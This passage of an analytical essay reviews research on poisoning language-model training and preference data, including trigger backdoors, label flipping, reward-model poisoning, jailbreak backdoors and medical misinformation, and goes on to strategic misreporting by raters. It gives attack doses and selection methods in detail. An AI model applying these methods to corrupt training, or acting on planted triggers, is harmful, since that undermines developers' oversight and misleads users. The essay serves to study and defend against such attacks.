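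Flynn and colleagues averaged the errors, so their penalty grows with the dataset, and they never let the poisoned share shrink. Their result therefore supports the claim that a rarely used direction is the easiest to poison, but not the claim that a constant number of examples is enough to poison it. The theoretical support for that second claim comes from Peinemann and colleagues, and it depends on the penalty staying fixed as the dataset grows. A made-up tag plausibly gives a language model a direction that clean text hardly uses, but none of these proofs covers a language model learning from ordinary documents.

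### The same ratings with and without a trigger

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct comparison for preference data. The researchers used 42,537 pairs of answers from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected to train models to be harmless. They poisoned a pair by swapping its labels, so that the rejected answer became the preferred one. In the version with a trigger, they also added a fixed phrase to the end of the prompt. They then used DPO to train open models with about 7 billion parameters on this data and measured how harmful the models' answers were.

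The researchers tried several ways of choosing which pairs to poison, including choosing at random. The most effective was to train a model on the clean data, calculate how strongly it had learned to favour the preferred answer in each pair, and then swap the labels on the pairs with the highest scores. For each version of the attack, the table shows roughly how much poisoned data random selection and this method needed to have similar effects.

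| Attack | Choice of pairs | Share of pairs poisoned | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a trigger (Llama 2) | Selected using the model | 0.5% | about 210 |
| With a trigger (Llama 2) | Random | 4% to 5% | about 1,700 to 2,100 |
| Without a trigger (Mistral) | Selected using the model | 25% | about 10,600 |
| Without a trigger (Mistral) | Random | 50% | about 21,300 |

The matches are approximate. After five passes through the data, the Llama 2 model with 0.5% selected poison scored 3.42 on a five-point scale of harmfulness rated by GPT-4, and the one with 4% random poison scored 3.43. On the researchers' other measure, a reward model trained on clean data, the scores were further apart, at 2.46 and 3.02. In Mistral, poisoning a selected 0.5% of pairs had much less effect than poisoning 1%, so even with a trigger, the 0.5% figure doesn't apply to every model.

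Still, attacks with a trigger work far better than attacks without one. Pathmanathan and colleagues report that in Mistral, poisoning random pairs with a trigger worked significantly better than poisoning selected pairs without one.

The voting calculation explains why the attack without a trigger needed so much poisoned data. If nearly all the original labels favour the harmless answer, flipping a random half of them leaves equal numbers on each side in every context, so the model no longer learns from the data to be harmless. With a trigger, every pair containing the phrase had a flipped label, so no data directly opposed the poisoned labels.

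The random attack with a trigger required well over a thousand pairs, although the simplest calculation would give only a handful. This is probably because contexts affect one another. Some 40,000 unpoisoned pairs trained the model to prefer harmless answers to similar prompts, and that preference would partly carry over to prompts with the trigger. DPO also has a setting that limits how far the model moves from its starting point, like the penalty in the calculation above. When the researchers loosened this limit, the poison had more effect.

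Pathmanathan and colleagues kept the dataset at one size, so we can't tell from their figures whether 1,700 random pairs would be enough in a dataset ten times larger. The calculation predicts that the attack without a trigger would need ten times as many pairs, because the honest ratings on the same behaviour would also have grown tenfold. It gives no clear prediction for the attack with a trigger, because the neighbouring honest data would have grown too.

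The results for randomly chosen pairs reflect a rater's position better than those for selected pairs. Selecting pairs as the researchers did requires the whole dataset, a model already trained on it and access to the probabilities that model assigns to each answer. Someone would also have to be able to change the label on any pair. An ordinary rater sees only the pairs they are given and doesn't know which will have the most effect. Using another model to find the influential pairs may not help much either. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for the other two models, and even Mistral and Google's Gemma shared only 22% of their top 0.5%.

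A strategic rater chooses which labels to flip. Someone who wants blunter answers can see which answer in a pair is blunter, and will lie only where it matters to them. This makes their lies more effective than the same number of random flips, even without access to the model's internals. But the other raters are judging the same quality, so the dataset still contains their opposing labels. The figure for random flips therefore seems a reasonable rough guide to how hard it is to change a behaviour that the whole dataset is about, though an observant rater would probably do somewhat better.

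### Changing beliefs without a trigger

Documents can also change what a model tells everyone. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tried to make models favour one thing over another in 100 comparisons. Half compared products, such as HP and Epson printers. The other half were factual, and for these the researchers promoted the wrong answer, for instance that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest or that Europe is larger than Africa.

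They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from invented conversations in which an assistant always favoured the chosen side. After fine-tuning the models and applying DPO, both with clean data, they compared the probabilities of opposite statements, as Graf and colleagues did with rival companies, using questions that had not appeared in training. The poisoned models still showed a consistent bias on both products and facts.

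The 0.1% share amounted to 100 million tokens, or about a million for each comparison if the researchers divided them evenly. That may well be more than all the honest text in the dataset that directly compares HP with Epson. Zhang and colleagues tested smaller doses only for an attack that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger. That attack survived the later training at 0.001% of the data. The experiment therefore shows that someone can change a model's stated beliefs without a trigger, but not that a few hundred documents would be enough.

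*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used much less poison. The researchers worked with The Pile, a public collection of training text that includes a great deal of medical research. Replacing 0.001% of its tokens with false medical claims made models more likely to produce harmful medical statements, while their scores on standard medical tests stayed the same. In that run, the researchers replaced a million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 false articles about vaccines, and harmful content rose by 4.8%, according to a passage from the study quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

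Opposing data for a specific false claim can be scarce even when honest text on the topic is plentiful, so this result doesn't necessarily count against the importance of opposing data. According to Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, The Pile mentions each of the study's 60 medical topics well over 200,000 times on average. But a mention of a vaccine is not necessarily evidence against a particular false claim about it. If an article invents a side effect, honest texts may not mention it, because nobody had thought to deny it. The medical poisoning also had a modest effect compared with a backdoor that turns a model's output into gibberish nearly every time, although it took eight times as many documents as the 250 in the trigger experiments.

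The medical experiments also show why it's risky to treat contexts as separate. In runs with more poison, the models produced more harmful content about medical subjects that the false articles had not targeted. According to the study's supplement, the larger attacks poisoned 0.5% and 1% of the training data, several hundred times the smallest dose. So someone who lies about one subject may also damage a model's answers on others, including some they want it to get right.

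It remains unclear how such attacks scale with the size of the training data. TechSpot quotes the researchers' estimate that poisoning Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate. That is twenty times as many articles for twenty times as much text, so the estimate assumes that success depends on the share of poisoned text. The voting calculation predicts the same if a larger dataset contains proportionally more honest text on the same claims. If no honest text addresses the claims, a number closer to the original 2,000 might be enough.

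### Does a niche topic behave like a trigger?

A trigger can be an ordinary feature of the data rather than a secret code. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes "natural Trojans", which arise without any attacker. A model that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and somebody can exploit that shortcut as if they had planted it. The shortcut forms because the training data contains too few cows elsewhere for the model to learn the difference.

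By the same reasoning, an ordinary topic could be almost as easy to influence as a trigger if few honest examples cover it. Suppose ten honest raters have compared a favourable and an unfavourable answer about a small local firm, and three preferred the favourable one. The firm's owner would need to add four votes to produce a tie. Unlike a backdoor, the change would affect everyone who asks about the firm.

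But the owner has to be able to concentrate their votes on the niche topic. If a developer collects a million comparisons, 100 of them about the firm, and assigns them to raters at random, an owner who submits 10,000 ratings (1% of the total) would rate the firm once on average. That is 1% of the votes about the firm, the same as their share of the whole dataset. With random assignment, then, the proportional bound roughly holds on niche topics too, apart from chance differences in who sees which pair.

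If users write their own prompts and rate the answers, the owner can ask about the firm as often as they like. If 100 honest comparisons split 30 to 70, the owner would need 40 more votes to reach a tie, far fewer than the 10,000 ratings they submitted in the other case. A poisoning attacker who writes whole documents always has this freedom. How much a rater gains from a niche topic depends on whether the system lets them choose what to rate.

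Even then, a model's answers on a niche topic are probably not quite as easy to change as its response to a made-up tag. Questions about a small firm use the same words as questions about other firms, so a model that has learned to describe businesses cautiously will probably describe this one somewhat cautiously too. Honest ratings of answers about other firms would therefore raise the number of votes the owner needs, perhaps considerably, given that random poisoning took more than a thousand pairs in the DPO experiments even with a trigger. If the owner wants answers that agree with the model's general habits, those same ratings would help them.

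Honest users can also counter this kind of manipulation more easily than a hidden trigger. A customer who notices that the model praises the firm too much can rate those answers down, but nobody can deliberately supply opposing data for a trigger they don't know about. When a context contains only a dozen or so votes, a few more honest ones could cancel out the owner's.

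## Poisoning through ratings instead of documents

People who rate a model's answers control less than someone who plants documents. A paid annotator often receives a prompt and two answers, and controls only the label, which marks one answer as better. A chatbot user also writes the prompt, but the model writes the answers. Someone who supplies whole comparisons, for example by publishing a dataset that developers download, can control the prompts, the answers and the labels. Since 2023, researchers have poisoned preference data using each of these kinds of access.

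### Supplying the answers as well as the labels

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker who adds invented comparisons to a public dataset so that the model will mention a particular company or group, either favorably or unfavorably. The six targets included Coca Cola, Pfizer, Shell and refugees. The researchers took prompts from existing datasets and had another language model write answers that resembled the good ones but mentioned the target. They added 3,500 poisoned comparisons to 349,000 derived from votes on Reddit (1%), and 2,000 to about 44,000 that Anthropic had collected to make models helpful (4.6%).

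They then trained a reward model on the mixture. A language model with 11 billion parameters generated 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best one, and they trained the language model on the chosen answers. They repeated this for three rounds and counted an attack as successful if the model mentioned the target in the desired way on a growing share of test prompts, reaching at least 10%. The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of target, sentiment and dataset. Praise was easier to plant than criticism. In 10 of the 12 attempts at praise, at least 95% of the model's answers mentioned the target favorably, while in five of the 12 attempts at criticism, 3% or fewer mentioned it unfavorably.

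This attack needs no trigger, and many people want a model to speak well of a company or badly of a cause. But few of them would want the model it produces. A model that praises Coca-Cola in nearly every answer would annoy its users and embarrass the company.

Unlike raters, the attacker also got the poisoned answers into the supervised fine-tuning data, so the language model learned to write them directly. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model already produces. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably need the clean model to mention the target already in more than about 5% of its answers. By that estimate, a rater who wants blunter answers has a better chance than one who wants the model to recommend a small firm, because models are sometimes blunt already but may never mention the firm.

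Someone with full control of the comparisons can teach a model to prefer an answer, but the model may still not write answers like it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the comparisons used for DPO encouraged models to volunteer negative opinions about AI when the subject came up. The models learned to favour the poisoned answer in nearly all training pairs, but this preference carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts. This may be because DPO doesn't directly maximise the chance of writing the preferred answer.

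Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, approached the problem mathematically. Their attacker can invent any comparison and wants to add as few as possible. If π† is the behaviour the attacker wants and π is the behaviour of the model trained on the original and added data together, the attacker's problem is to

minimise the number of added comparisons, subject to ‖π† − π‖ ≤ ε,

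where ε is the largest difference that the attacker will accept. The answer depends on the size of the original dataset and on how far it already agrees with the attacker's target. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) summarises the result as showing that the attacker needs a number of comparisons proportional to the size of the original dataset.

This doesn't contradict the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, because a backdoor changes the model's response to one trigger, while the target in this theory covers its behaviour on every prompt. Most strategic raters fall between these two cases, because they care about one quality of the model's answers or about one subject.

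### Writing the prompts and choosing between answers

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) is about a dishonest annotator who writes a prompt, receives two answers from the model and labels one as better. Some real annotators have this much access. In the Anthropic dataset used in the study, whoever wrote a prompt also judged the answers to it. The attacker adds a trigger to harmful requests and labels the more harmful answer as better, so that the finished model will comply with any harmful request that contains the trigger.

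The reward model was easy to corrupt. Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, reduced its accuracy at recognising the safer answer after a trigger from 73% to about 43%. Poisoning the conversations with the most harmful answers was only slightly more effective than poisoning random ones, at least in the reward model. But the language model trained against that reward model was much more resistant. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters both needed about 5% poisoned data, or some 2,100 comparisons, before the trigger worked reliably.

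During reinforcement learning, the attacker can't supply harmful answers or label the model's new ones. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF resists poison because it already has to cope with a lot of disagreement between honest annotators. Poisoning 3% of the ratings was enough when the attack targeted only one harmful topic, murder, though the model then complied much less on other topics. It was also enough when reinforcement learning ran for two passes instead of one, but the attack worked less well than with 5% and a single pass.

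The researchers took that last result as a sign that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees. This is fairly weak evidence, because training on the same prompts twice is different from training on twice as many prompts. They never varied the dataset's size, so we can't tell from the experiments whether a larger one would have required more than 2,100 poisoned comparisons.

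Hardly any honest rater wants a secret word that unlocks harmful answers. A crime novelist might want fewer refusals about murder, but without having to type a trigger. The novelist's ratings would then conflict with those of every annotator who labelled such refusals as correct. Success with a trigger is therefore weak evidence about the novelist's chances, as it was in the DPO experiments, where attacks without a trigger needed far more poisoned data.

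Later research has made triggers more natural. *GREAT* (Dutta, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used angry language in violent requests as the trigger, and angry phrases that had not appeared in training also activated the backdoor. A backdoor can therefore apply to a kind of user or situation instead of a fixed phrase. Many sincere preferences do too, such as wanting a model to be gentler with people who are upset. But the attacker in *GREAT* still wanted harmful answers and could add angry text to the training prompts.

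### One chatbot user with prompts and votes

The attacker in Hilel and colleagues' experiments comes closest to an ordinary chatbot user. The attacker could write prompts and vote on the replies, but couldn't write the replies or change the dataset in any other way. The attacker worded prompts so that the model would sometimes state a chosen falsehood, then voted for the falsehood and against the truthful alternative. The researchers trained a model on these votes together with clean feedback, then tested whether it would repeat the falsehood to someone who asked an ordinary question.

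Most of the experiments used Zephyr, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters, and the KTO method. The clean feedback came from a public collection of rated answers to general prompts. In the main tests, the model had to choose between a true statement and a false one.

One falsehood was that an invented animal exists. Before the attack, the model chose the false statement 5% of the time. After training on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned, it did so 51% of the time, or 65% when the attacker's prompts also included the question they hoped to influence. The researchers also put the false answers directly into the training data, as an attacker with full access could, which raised the figure to 97%. The attacker with only prompts and votes therefore achieved about two-thirds of the increase that full access produced.

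The researchers also tried false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index in one day. The untrained model already chose the false headline 34% of the time. In the July 2025 version of the paper, 1,000 poisoned votes raised this to 85% with 2,000 clean examples in the training data, and to 73% with 10,000.

The increase over the 34% baseline shrank from 51 points to 39 when the poisoned share of the data fell from 33% to 9%. An effect proportional to the share would have shrunk to about 14 points. This supports the researchers' conclusion that the number of poisoned votes matters more than their share, although the clean data weakened the attack somewhat.

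The size of that last attack is uncertain because the 2026 version of the paper describes the 73% result as a ratio of 1 poisoned example to 100 clean ones, which would mean 100 poisoned votes instead of 1,000. This tenfold difference matters a great deal for judging what one person could do.

The attack on computer code had a weaker result in the two-way test. The attacker wanted the model to write programs that skip a standard security check when connecting to a website. After training with 200 poisoned votes among 2,000 examples, the model chose the insecure version over the secure one 53% of the time.

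### Choosing a falsehood and writing one

The 2026 version also tests the models with open questions, which is how people normally use a chatbot. The results differ sharply from those of the multiple-choice tests. With up to 5,000 training examples, even when 40% of them were poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. When the researchers poisoned half of a set of 10,000, the model gave the false answer 16% of the time. Hilel and colleagues' poster about the work reports similarly low figures at large volumes of data, with 11% for the invented animal and 8% for the news.

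By contrast, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of open-ended programming tasks after only 200 poisoned votes among 2,000 examples. The researchers suggest that feedback can strengthen a model's existing tendencies more easily than it can replace its beliefs. This is a single comparison between quite different tasks, but it fits the estimate in *Best-of-Venom* that poisoning the reward model alone works only when the language model already produces the attacker's desired answers often enough.

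If the explanation is right, votes may influence a model's style more easily than its factual claims. Models' answers already vary in how blunt, long or formal they are, so a rater can wait for one they like and vote for it. But other raters also see that variation and can vote the other way.

The training method also made a large difference. With DPO instead of KTO and 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the effect was about 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. Hilel and colleagues call this comparable to KTO and conclude that the weakness doesn't depend on the method. That seems too strong for multiple choice, where the same attack under KTO had taken the model from 5% to 65%. The DPO result shows that the attack is possible with more than one method, but not that it is equally serious with each.

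### How close this comes to a strategic rater

Two of the main differences between poisoning and misreporting do not apply to these experiments. The changed behaviour appeared on ordinary questions, without a trigger. The attacker also used the same channel as everyone else, so a person who cannot edit the training data can still do harm.

The lack of opposing votes is a bigger obstacle to applying the results to raters. The clean feedback covered general topics, not the invented animal or the false headlines. The researchers suggest that it failed to cancel the poison because the two were "largely orthogonal", meaning they pushed the model in unrelated directions. The invented animal resembles a backdoor in this respect, because nobody else has a reason to vote on a creature that doesn't exist. But if a real chatbot reported a stock market crash that hadn't happened, many users would notice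 and vote against it.

A popular style is even less like the invented animal, because thousands of other people also rate it. Nobody has repeated these experiments with many clean votes on the targeted behaviour, which would be the most useful next test. The existing results may be a reasonable guide for a niche subject that other users never rate.

The attacker also had to design the prompts, because the model would hardly ever have described the invented animal on its own. Using a larger model may not prevent the attack. GPT-5, a far more capable model from OpenAI, produced the attacker's statement in 43% of attempts, compared with 47% for Qwen 2.5, another 7-billion-parameter model, and 68% for Zephyr. But the researchers didn't train GPT-5 on the resulting votes, so the experiment shows only that an attacker can get such a model to produce a statement to vote on.

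A strategic rater with a preference about style could use the chatbot as usual and exaggerate in their ratings, which takes less skill than the attack and gives an operator less to notice. But the attacker's specially written prompts can concentrate hundreds of votes on one claim, while casual voting would spread the same number over many subjects.

### Changing only the labels

Many paid annotators can't choose their prompts. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known experiment on label changes alone in *RLHFPoison*. They tried to make a model write longer answers, and their main attack used no trigger. They chose this goal because companies often charge by the token, so longer answers cost users more. But many honest people also prefer more detail, so this target is unusually close to what an ordinary rater might want.

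The researchers used a public dataset of about 330,000 comparisons labelled for harmlessness. Their method, RankPoison, took the pairs in which the annotator had preferred the shorter answer, kept those where reversing the label would do the least damage to the model's safety, and reversed the ones with the largest difference in length. They compared this with reversing the same number of labels chosen at random from all the pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred.

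| Labels reversed | Average answer length, in tokens | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | – | 7.4% |
| 5%, at random | 74 | 57% | 13.7% |
| 5%, selected by RankPoison | 86 | 73% | 9.9% |

With 1% of the labels reversed, neither method made answers longer. RankPoison needed at least 3%, or about 9,900 labels. Like the selection method in the DPO experiments, it requires access to the whole dataset, which no annotator has.

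The random version therefore better indicates how much influence a strategic rater would have. In the main experiment, it lengthened the average answer by about a sixth and nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers. It had practically no effect on length when Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Anthropic's harmlessness data. A rater who wanted more detail would have got a little more in the main experiment, but the model would also have become noticeably less safe.

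In another test, the researchers reversed 5% of the labels to favour answers with more exclamation marks. The frequency of exclamation marks in the model's answers rose from 1.7% to 76%, a far larger change than the one in length. Perhaps the honest labels did little to counteract this because the annotators were judging harm and rarely compared answers that differed in punctuation. If so, a rater with an unusual taste in style could have more influence than one with a common taste, even if both change the same number of labels.

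### What one false label does

For a simplified kind of model, the effect of reversing a label is easy to calculate. Let m be the margin by which the model favours the answer that the rater honestly prefers. Under DPO, an honest label contributes ln(1 + e^(−m)) to the training error, and a reversed label contributes ln(1 + e^m). Training adjusts the model according to the slopes of these expressions, which are

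−1 / (1 + e^m) for the honest label, and 1 / (1 + e^(−m)) for the reversed one.

The two slopes differ by exactly 1 for every value of m, so reversing a label always adds the same push towards the other answer, whether the model was undecided or nearly certain. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* makes this observation about models that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. In such a model, the direction of the push depends only on how the two answers differ.

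The effects of several reversed labels add up. If the answers always differ in length, a rater who keeps choosing the longer one pushes the model towards longer answers, while the effects of the answers' other differences tend to cancel out. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that preference data also contains false labels from ordinary mistakes and annotators' limited expertise. Random mistakes also mostly cancel out, so a method that tolerates many of them may still be vulnerable to a smaller number of lies that all favour the same trait.

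Real language models don't have fixed features, however, so the push from each reversed label will vary during training.

Some attackers may need less than the 3% that RankPoison needed. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) presents a method that takes a poisoned dataset and looks for another that would produce the same reward model with fewer reversed labels. This helps someone who can see and edit the dataset, but an annotator with a fixed set of comparisons can't use it.

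### How much of the data does one person supply?

Small teams of annotators have produced some influential datasets. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, and in a pool of that size the average member supplies 2.5% of the labels. The table compares that share with the amounts of poison that worked in the experiments. Its last column shows how many average members of a 40-person pool would supply the same share as the poison.

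| Experiment | What the attacker controlled | Amount of poison | Share of data | Average members of a 40-person pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, praise or criticism | Answers and labels | 3,500 comparisons | 1% | 0.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, longer answers | Any label in the dataset | about 9,900 labels | 3% | 1.2 |
| Rando and Tramèr, trigger for harmful answers | Prompts and labels | about 2,100 comparisons | 5% | 2 |
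| Hilel and colleagues, invented animal | Prompts and votes | 200 votes | 10% | 4 |

Judged only by their share of the ratings, one or two annotators in a small pool could come close to several of these thresholds. Annotators also work at different speeds, so the most active one may supply well over 2.5%.

But a strategic rater can't usefully falsify every label. In the experiment on length, the clean reward model preferred the shorter answer in about 58% of test pairs. If honest annotators have similar preferences, someone who supplies 2.5% of the labels and always picks the longer answer changes only about 1.5% of the dataset's labels, because they would have picked the longer answer in the rest anyway. This is between the 1% that failed and the 3% that worked when RankPoison selected the pairs. It would take about three and a half such annotators to change 5% of the labels, the amount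 that had a modest effect in one dataset and almost none in the other.

In a pool of 1,000 annotators, the average share falls to 0.1%, well below every amount in the table. One person would need an unusually large share of the work, a subject that few others rate, or help from many colleagues.

A chatbot user's share is likely to be smaller still. Suppose a company collects a million votes between training runs. A user who casts 50 votes a day could supply 1,000 of them, or 0.1%, in about three weeks. To supply 10%, as in the experiment with the invented animal, they would have to add more than 100,000 votes.

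If only the number of votes mattered, the user's 1,000 might be plenty. The results on financial news don't show whether that is true, because they stop at 10,000 clean examples. The attack lost 12 points when the number of clean examples rose from 2,000 to 10,000. If it lost another 12 points with every further fivefold increase, an attack with 1,000 votes would be only about 5 points above the baseline at a million clean examples. Two measurements are far too few to establish such a trend, and the losses could level off, but there is also not enough data to conclude that a thousand votes would keep their effect at the scale of a large product.

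Developers may also give user votes less weight than these experiments did. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a production chatbot, reports that models trained to predict thumbs-up votes were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. Users tended to vote at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries were common, and often gave no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question. The chatbot's developers therefore use predicted votes only as additional scores when ranking candidate answers for training. Hilel and colleagues trained their models directly on the votes, so their results probably overstate the effect the same votes would have on a chatbot trained this way.

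## How a rater gains by misreporting preferences

A strategic rater's lie pays only if the rater prefers the resulting model to the one that their honest ratings would have produced.

### Defining a gain

Kleine Buening and colleagues turned this comparison into a definition. In their framework, k raters each judge a fixed set of n comparisons. Every answer has measurable features, such as how blunt or how detailed it is, and each rater gives every feature a weight. A rater's score for an answer is

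score = θ₁ × φ₁ + θ₂ × φ₂ + … ,

where φ₁ is the amount of the first feature in the answer and θ₁ is the weight this rater gives it. The rater's utility is the average score they would give the finished model's answers, over all the prompts it receives. So these raters care only about how the model behaves, and not about pay or about whether the reward model agrees with them.

A rater lies by choosing between answers as if they had different weights. A training rule is strategyproof if, for every rater and whatever the other raters submit,

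expected utility from honest choices ≥ expected utility from choices based on any invented weights.

A rule is ε-strategyproof if a rater can gain at most ε by lying instead of reporting honestly. Strategyproofness and ε-strategyproofness are both strict requirements because they must hold even when other raters lie. A rater under a strategyproof rule therefore never needs to guess what others will do.

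This framework doesn't describe a poisoning attacker well. We could invent weights that make any behaviour desirable, including gibberish after a secret tag, but the attacker has no honest ratings to compare the attack with. Strategyproofness wouldn't stop the attacker. If a model followed the wishes of one chosen rater, nobody would have a reason to lie, because the chosen rater would already get what they wanted and the others would have no influence. But if the chosen rater were a saboteur, they could make the model do whatever they liked.

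### Exaggerating a mild preference

Suppose a rater prefers answer A to answer B 70% of the time and supplies 100 of the 10,000 comparisons between them. The other 9,900 comparisons split evenly. If the rater reports honestly, A wins 4,950 + 70 comparisons, or 50.2%. Choosing A every time raises its share to 50.5%.

What this buys the rater depends on how training uses the votes. If the finished model picks A or B with the fitted probabilities, it will pick A 0.3 percentage points more often, and the rater gains

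gain = s × g × (1 − P),

where s is their share of the votes, g is the real gap between their scores for the two answers and P is the probability that they would honestly pick A. Here that is 0.01 × 0.85 × 0.3, or about 0.0025. The gain is largest for someone with a moderate preference, who would honestly pick A about 78% of the time. A rater who already picks A 99% of the time has hardly anything left to exaggerate, and one who picks it 51% of the time hardly cares.

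Wojtowicz and colleagues proved a general version of this for ordinary RLHF, in which developers pool everyone's votes. They assumed that each rater has a fixed share of the votes on every question, which makes the finished model's effect on people's welfare a weighted average of the effects that each rater's reported preferences would have had alone. A rater does better by doubling all their reported weights than by reporting them honestly, and better still by tripling them. No exaggeration is optimal, because a slightly larger one always benefits the rater slightly more.

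If training instead pushes the model all the way to the more popular answer, lying gains the rater nothing here, because the 70 votes they would honestly give A already put it ahead. The lie changes the winner only if the other raters gave A between 4,901 and 4,929 of their 9,900 votes. The rater probably won't know whether the vote is that close, but always voting for A can't hurt them.

It is debatable whether this counts as lying. If the 70% means that A suits the rater better on 70% of occasions, 30 of their 100 votes are false. But if they like A better overall and waver when asked, always voting for A might be the most accurate answer they can give. Kleine Buening and colleagues define misreporting through invented weights rather than individual flipped votes, partly so that noise correction of this kind isn't mistaken for manipulation.

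Wojtowicz and colleagues also found that the incentive to misreport disappears if every rater always picks the answer they prefer, because votes then show only which answer a rater prefers, not how strongly. Their result assumes that the finished model faces the same kinds of choices as the raters did, in the same proportions. The developer also can't use such votes to tell a slight preference from a strong one.

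### More votes and chosen questions

An and Du point out that raters who understand how a system combines their feedback can influence the result through the comparisons they provide as well as how they label them, so they may not need to give false labels.

An honest rater can have the same effect as the exaggerator by voting more. If they cast 250 votes, 175 for A and 75 for B, they add 100 to A's lead, as the exaggerator does with 100 votes for A. A rater can also favor A without lying by voting only when they prefer A and skipping the other comparisons. After seeing 100 comparisons, they have cast 70 votes for A and none for B, which gives A about 50.35%, halfway between the honest and dishonest results. If they continue until they have cast 100 votes, they match the exaggerator exactly.

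Users who write their own prompts can also ask about the subjects they care about, or ask in ways that tend to produce the kind of answer they want to reward. The definition of strategyproofness above covers none of these methods, because it assumes that each rater has a fixed set of comparisons. A rule could meet that definition and still reward people for voting more often.

### Pretending to dislike something

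A rater can also invent a preference instead of exaggerating a real one. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two raters and two possible answers, each described by two features. Suppose the features are bluntness and warmth, in that order. Rater 1 cares only about bluntness, with weights (1, 0), and rater 2 cares only about warmth, with weights (0, 1). Answer A has features (1/2, 1/2), and answer B has (3/4, 0). The training rule estimates each rater's weights and picks the answer with the highest total score.

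| | Rater 1's reported score | Rater 2's reported score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A, both honest | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Answer B, both honest | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Answer A, rater 1 reports (1, −1) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Answer B, rater 1 reports (1, −1) | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

If both raters are honest, A wins and rater 1 gets 1/2. If rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like bluntness, B wins and rater 1 gets 3/4. Rater 2 then drops from 1/2 to 0, and the real total falls from 1 to 3/4.

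The lie can be smaller, since any pretended dislike of warmth stronger than 1/2 is enough. Rater 1 could also exaggerate their taste for bluntness, but they would have to more than double it. To report (1, −1) through votes, Rater 1 picks the colder of two equally blunt answers more than half the time. If they voted honestly, they would pick each answer half the time.

Rater 2 can retaliate by reporting (−1, 1). The two sets of reported weights then sum to zero, so A and B tie, and the developer learns nothing about what either person wants.

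A rater can also gain by misreporting when the rule protects the worst-off rater by maximising the lowest score. Kleine Buening and colleagues kept the same two answers but gave rater 2 weights of (1/2, 1/2). With honest reports, the rule picks A, because A gives both raters 1/2 while B would give rater 2 only 3/8. If rater 1 instead reports (1, −1), A appears to give them nothing. The rule then picks B, and rater 1 gets 3/4.

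### Voting against a rival answer

With more than two answers, a rater can gain without exaggerating or lying about their favourite. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count when raters disagree and the reward model isn't given information about who cast each vote. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The proof assumes plenty of data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

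Borda count is well known to reward misreporting. Suppose three raters compare four answers: a balanced one, a blunt one, a gentle one and a rambling one. Raters 1 and 2 rank them in that order, from best to worst. Rater 3 has the same ranking, except with the blunt answer above the balanced one. Each rater judges all six pairs once.

| Answer | Wins if all are honest | Wins if rater 3 lies |
|---|---|---|
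| Balanced | 8 | 6 |
| Blunt | 7 | 7 |
| Gentle | 3 | 4 |
| Rambling | 0 | 1 |

Rater 3 lies in only two comparisons, once by picking the gentle answer over the balanced one and once by picking the rambling answer over the balanced one. These lies make the blunt answer win, even though it appears in neither comparison. An operator who checked rater 3's votes in comparisons that include the blunt answer would find that they were all honest.

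Wojtowicz and colleagues found that nobody gains from misreporting when votes show only which answer each rater prefers, but they assume a different use of the finished model from the Borda example. They assume that the model will choose between the same pairs of answers the raters saw, so rater 3's false vote for the rambling answer makes the model more likely to ramble when the only alternative is the balanced answer. In the Borda example, the model gives whichever answer scores highest overall. The rambling answer never does, so the false vote does rater 3 no harm. The Borda example is probably closer to practice, because a chatbot can choose among a vast number of possible answers and reinforcement learning pushes it towards those with high scores, although developers also limit how far training can move the model.

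Such lies can sometimes improve the overall outcome. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while a minority badly need to know about it. Honest votes can't show how much more the minority cares, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. If a few low-income students voted strategically and got the chatbot to mention the grant, total welfare would rise.

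### How one rater can ruin the outcome

Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that a single strategic rater can cause arbitrarily large misalignment with what everyone wants. Their proof uses a feature that nobody values. Suppose the features are clarity, mentions of one rater's favourite author, and semicolons, which nobody cares about. A hundred raters care slightly about clarity, with weights of (0.01, 0, 0). The last rater cares only about the author, with weights of (0, 1, 0). The overall size of each rater's reported weights can't exceed 1.
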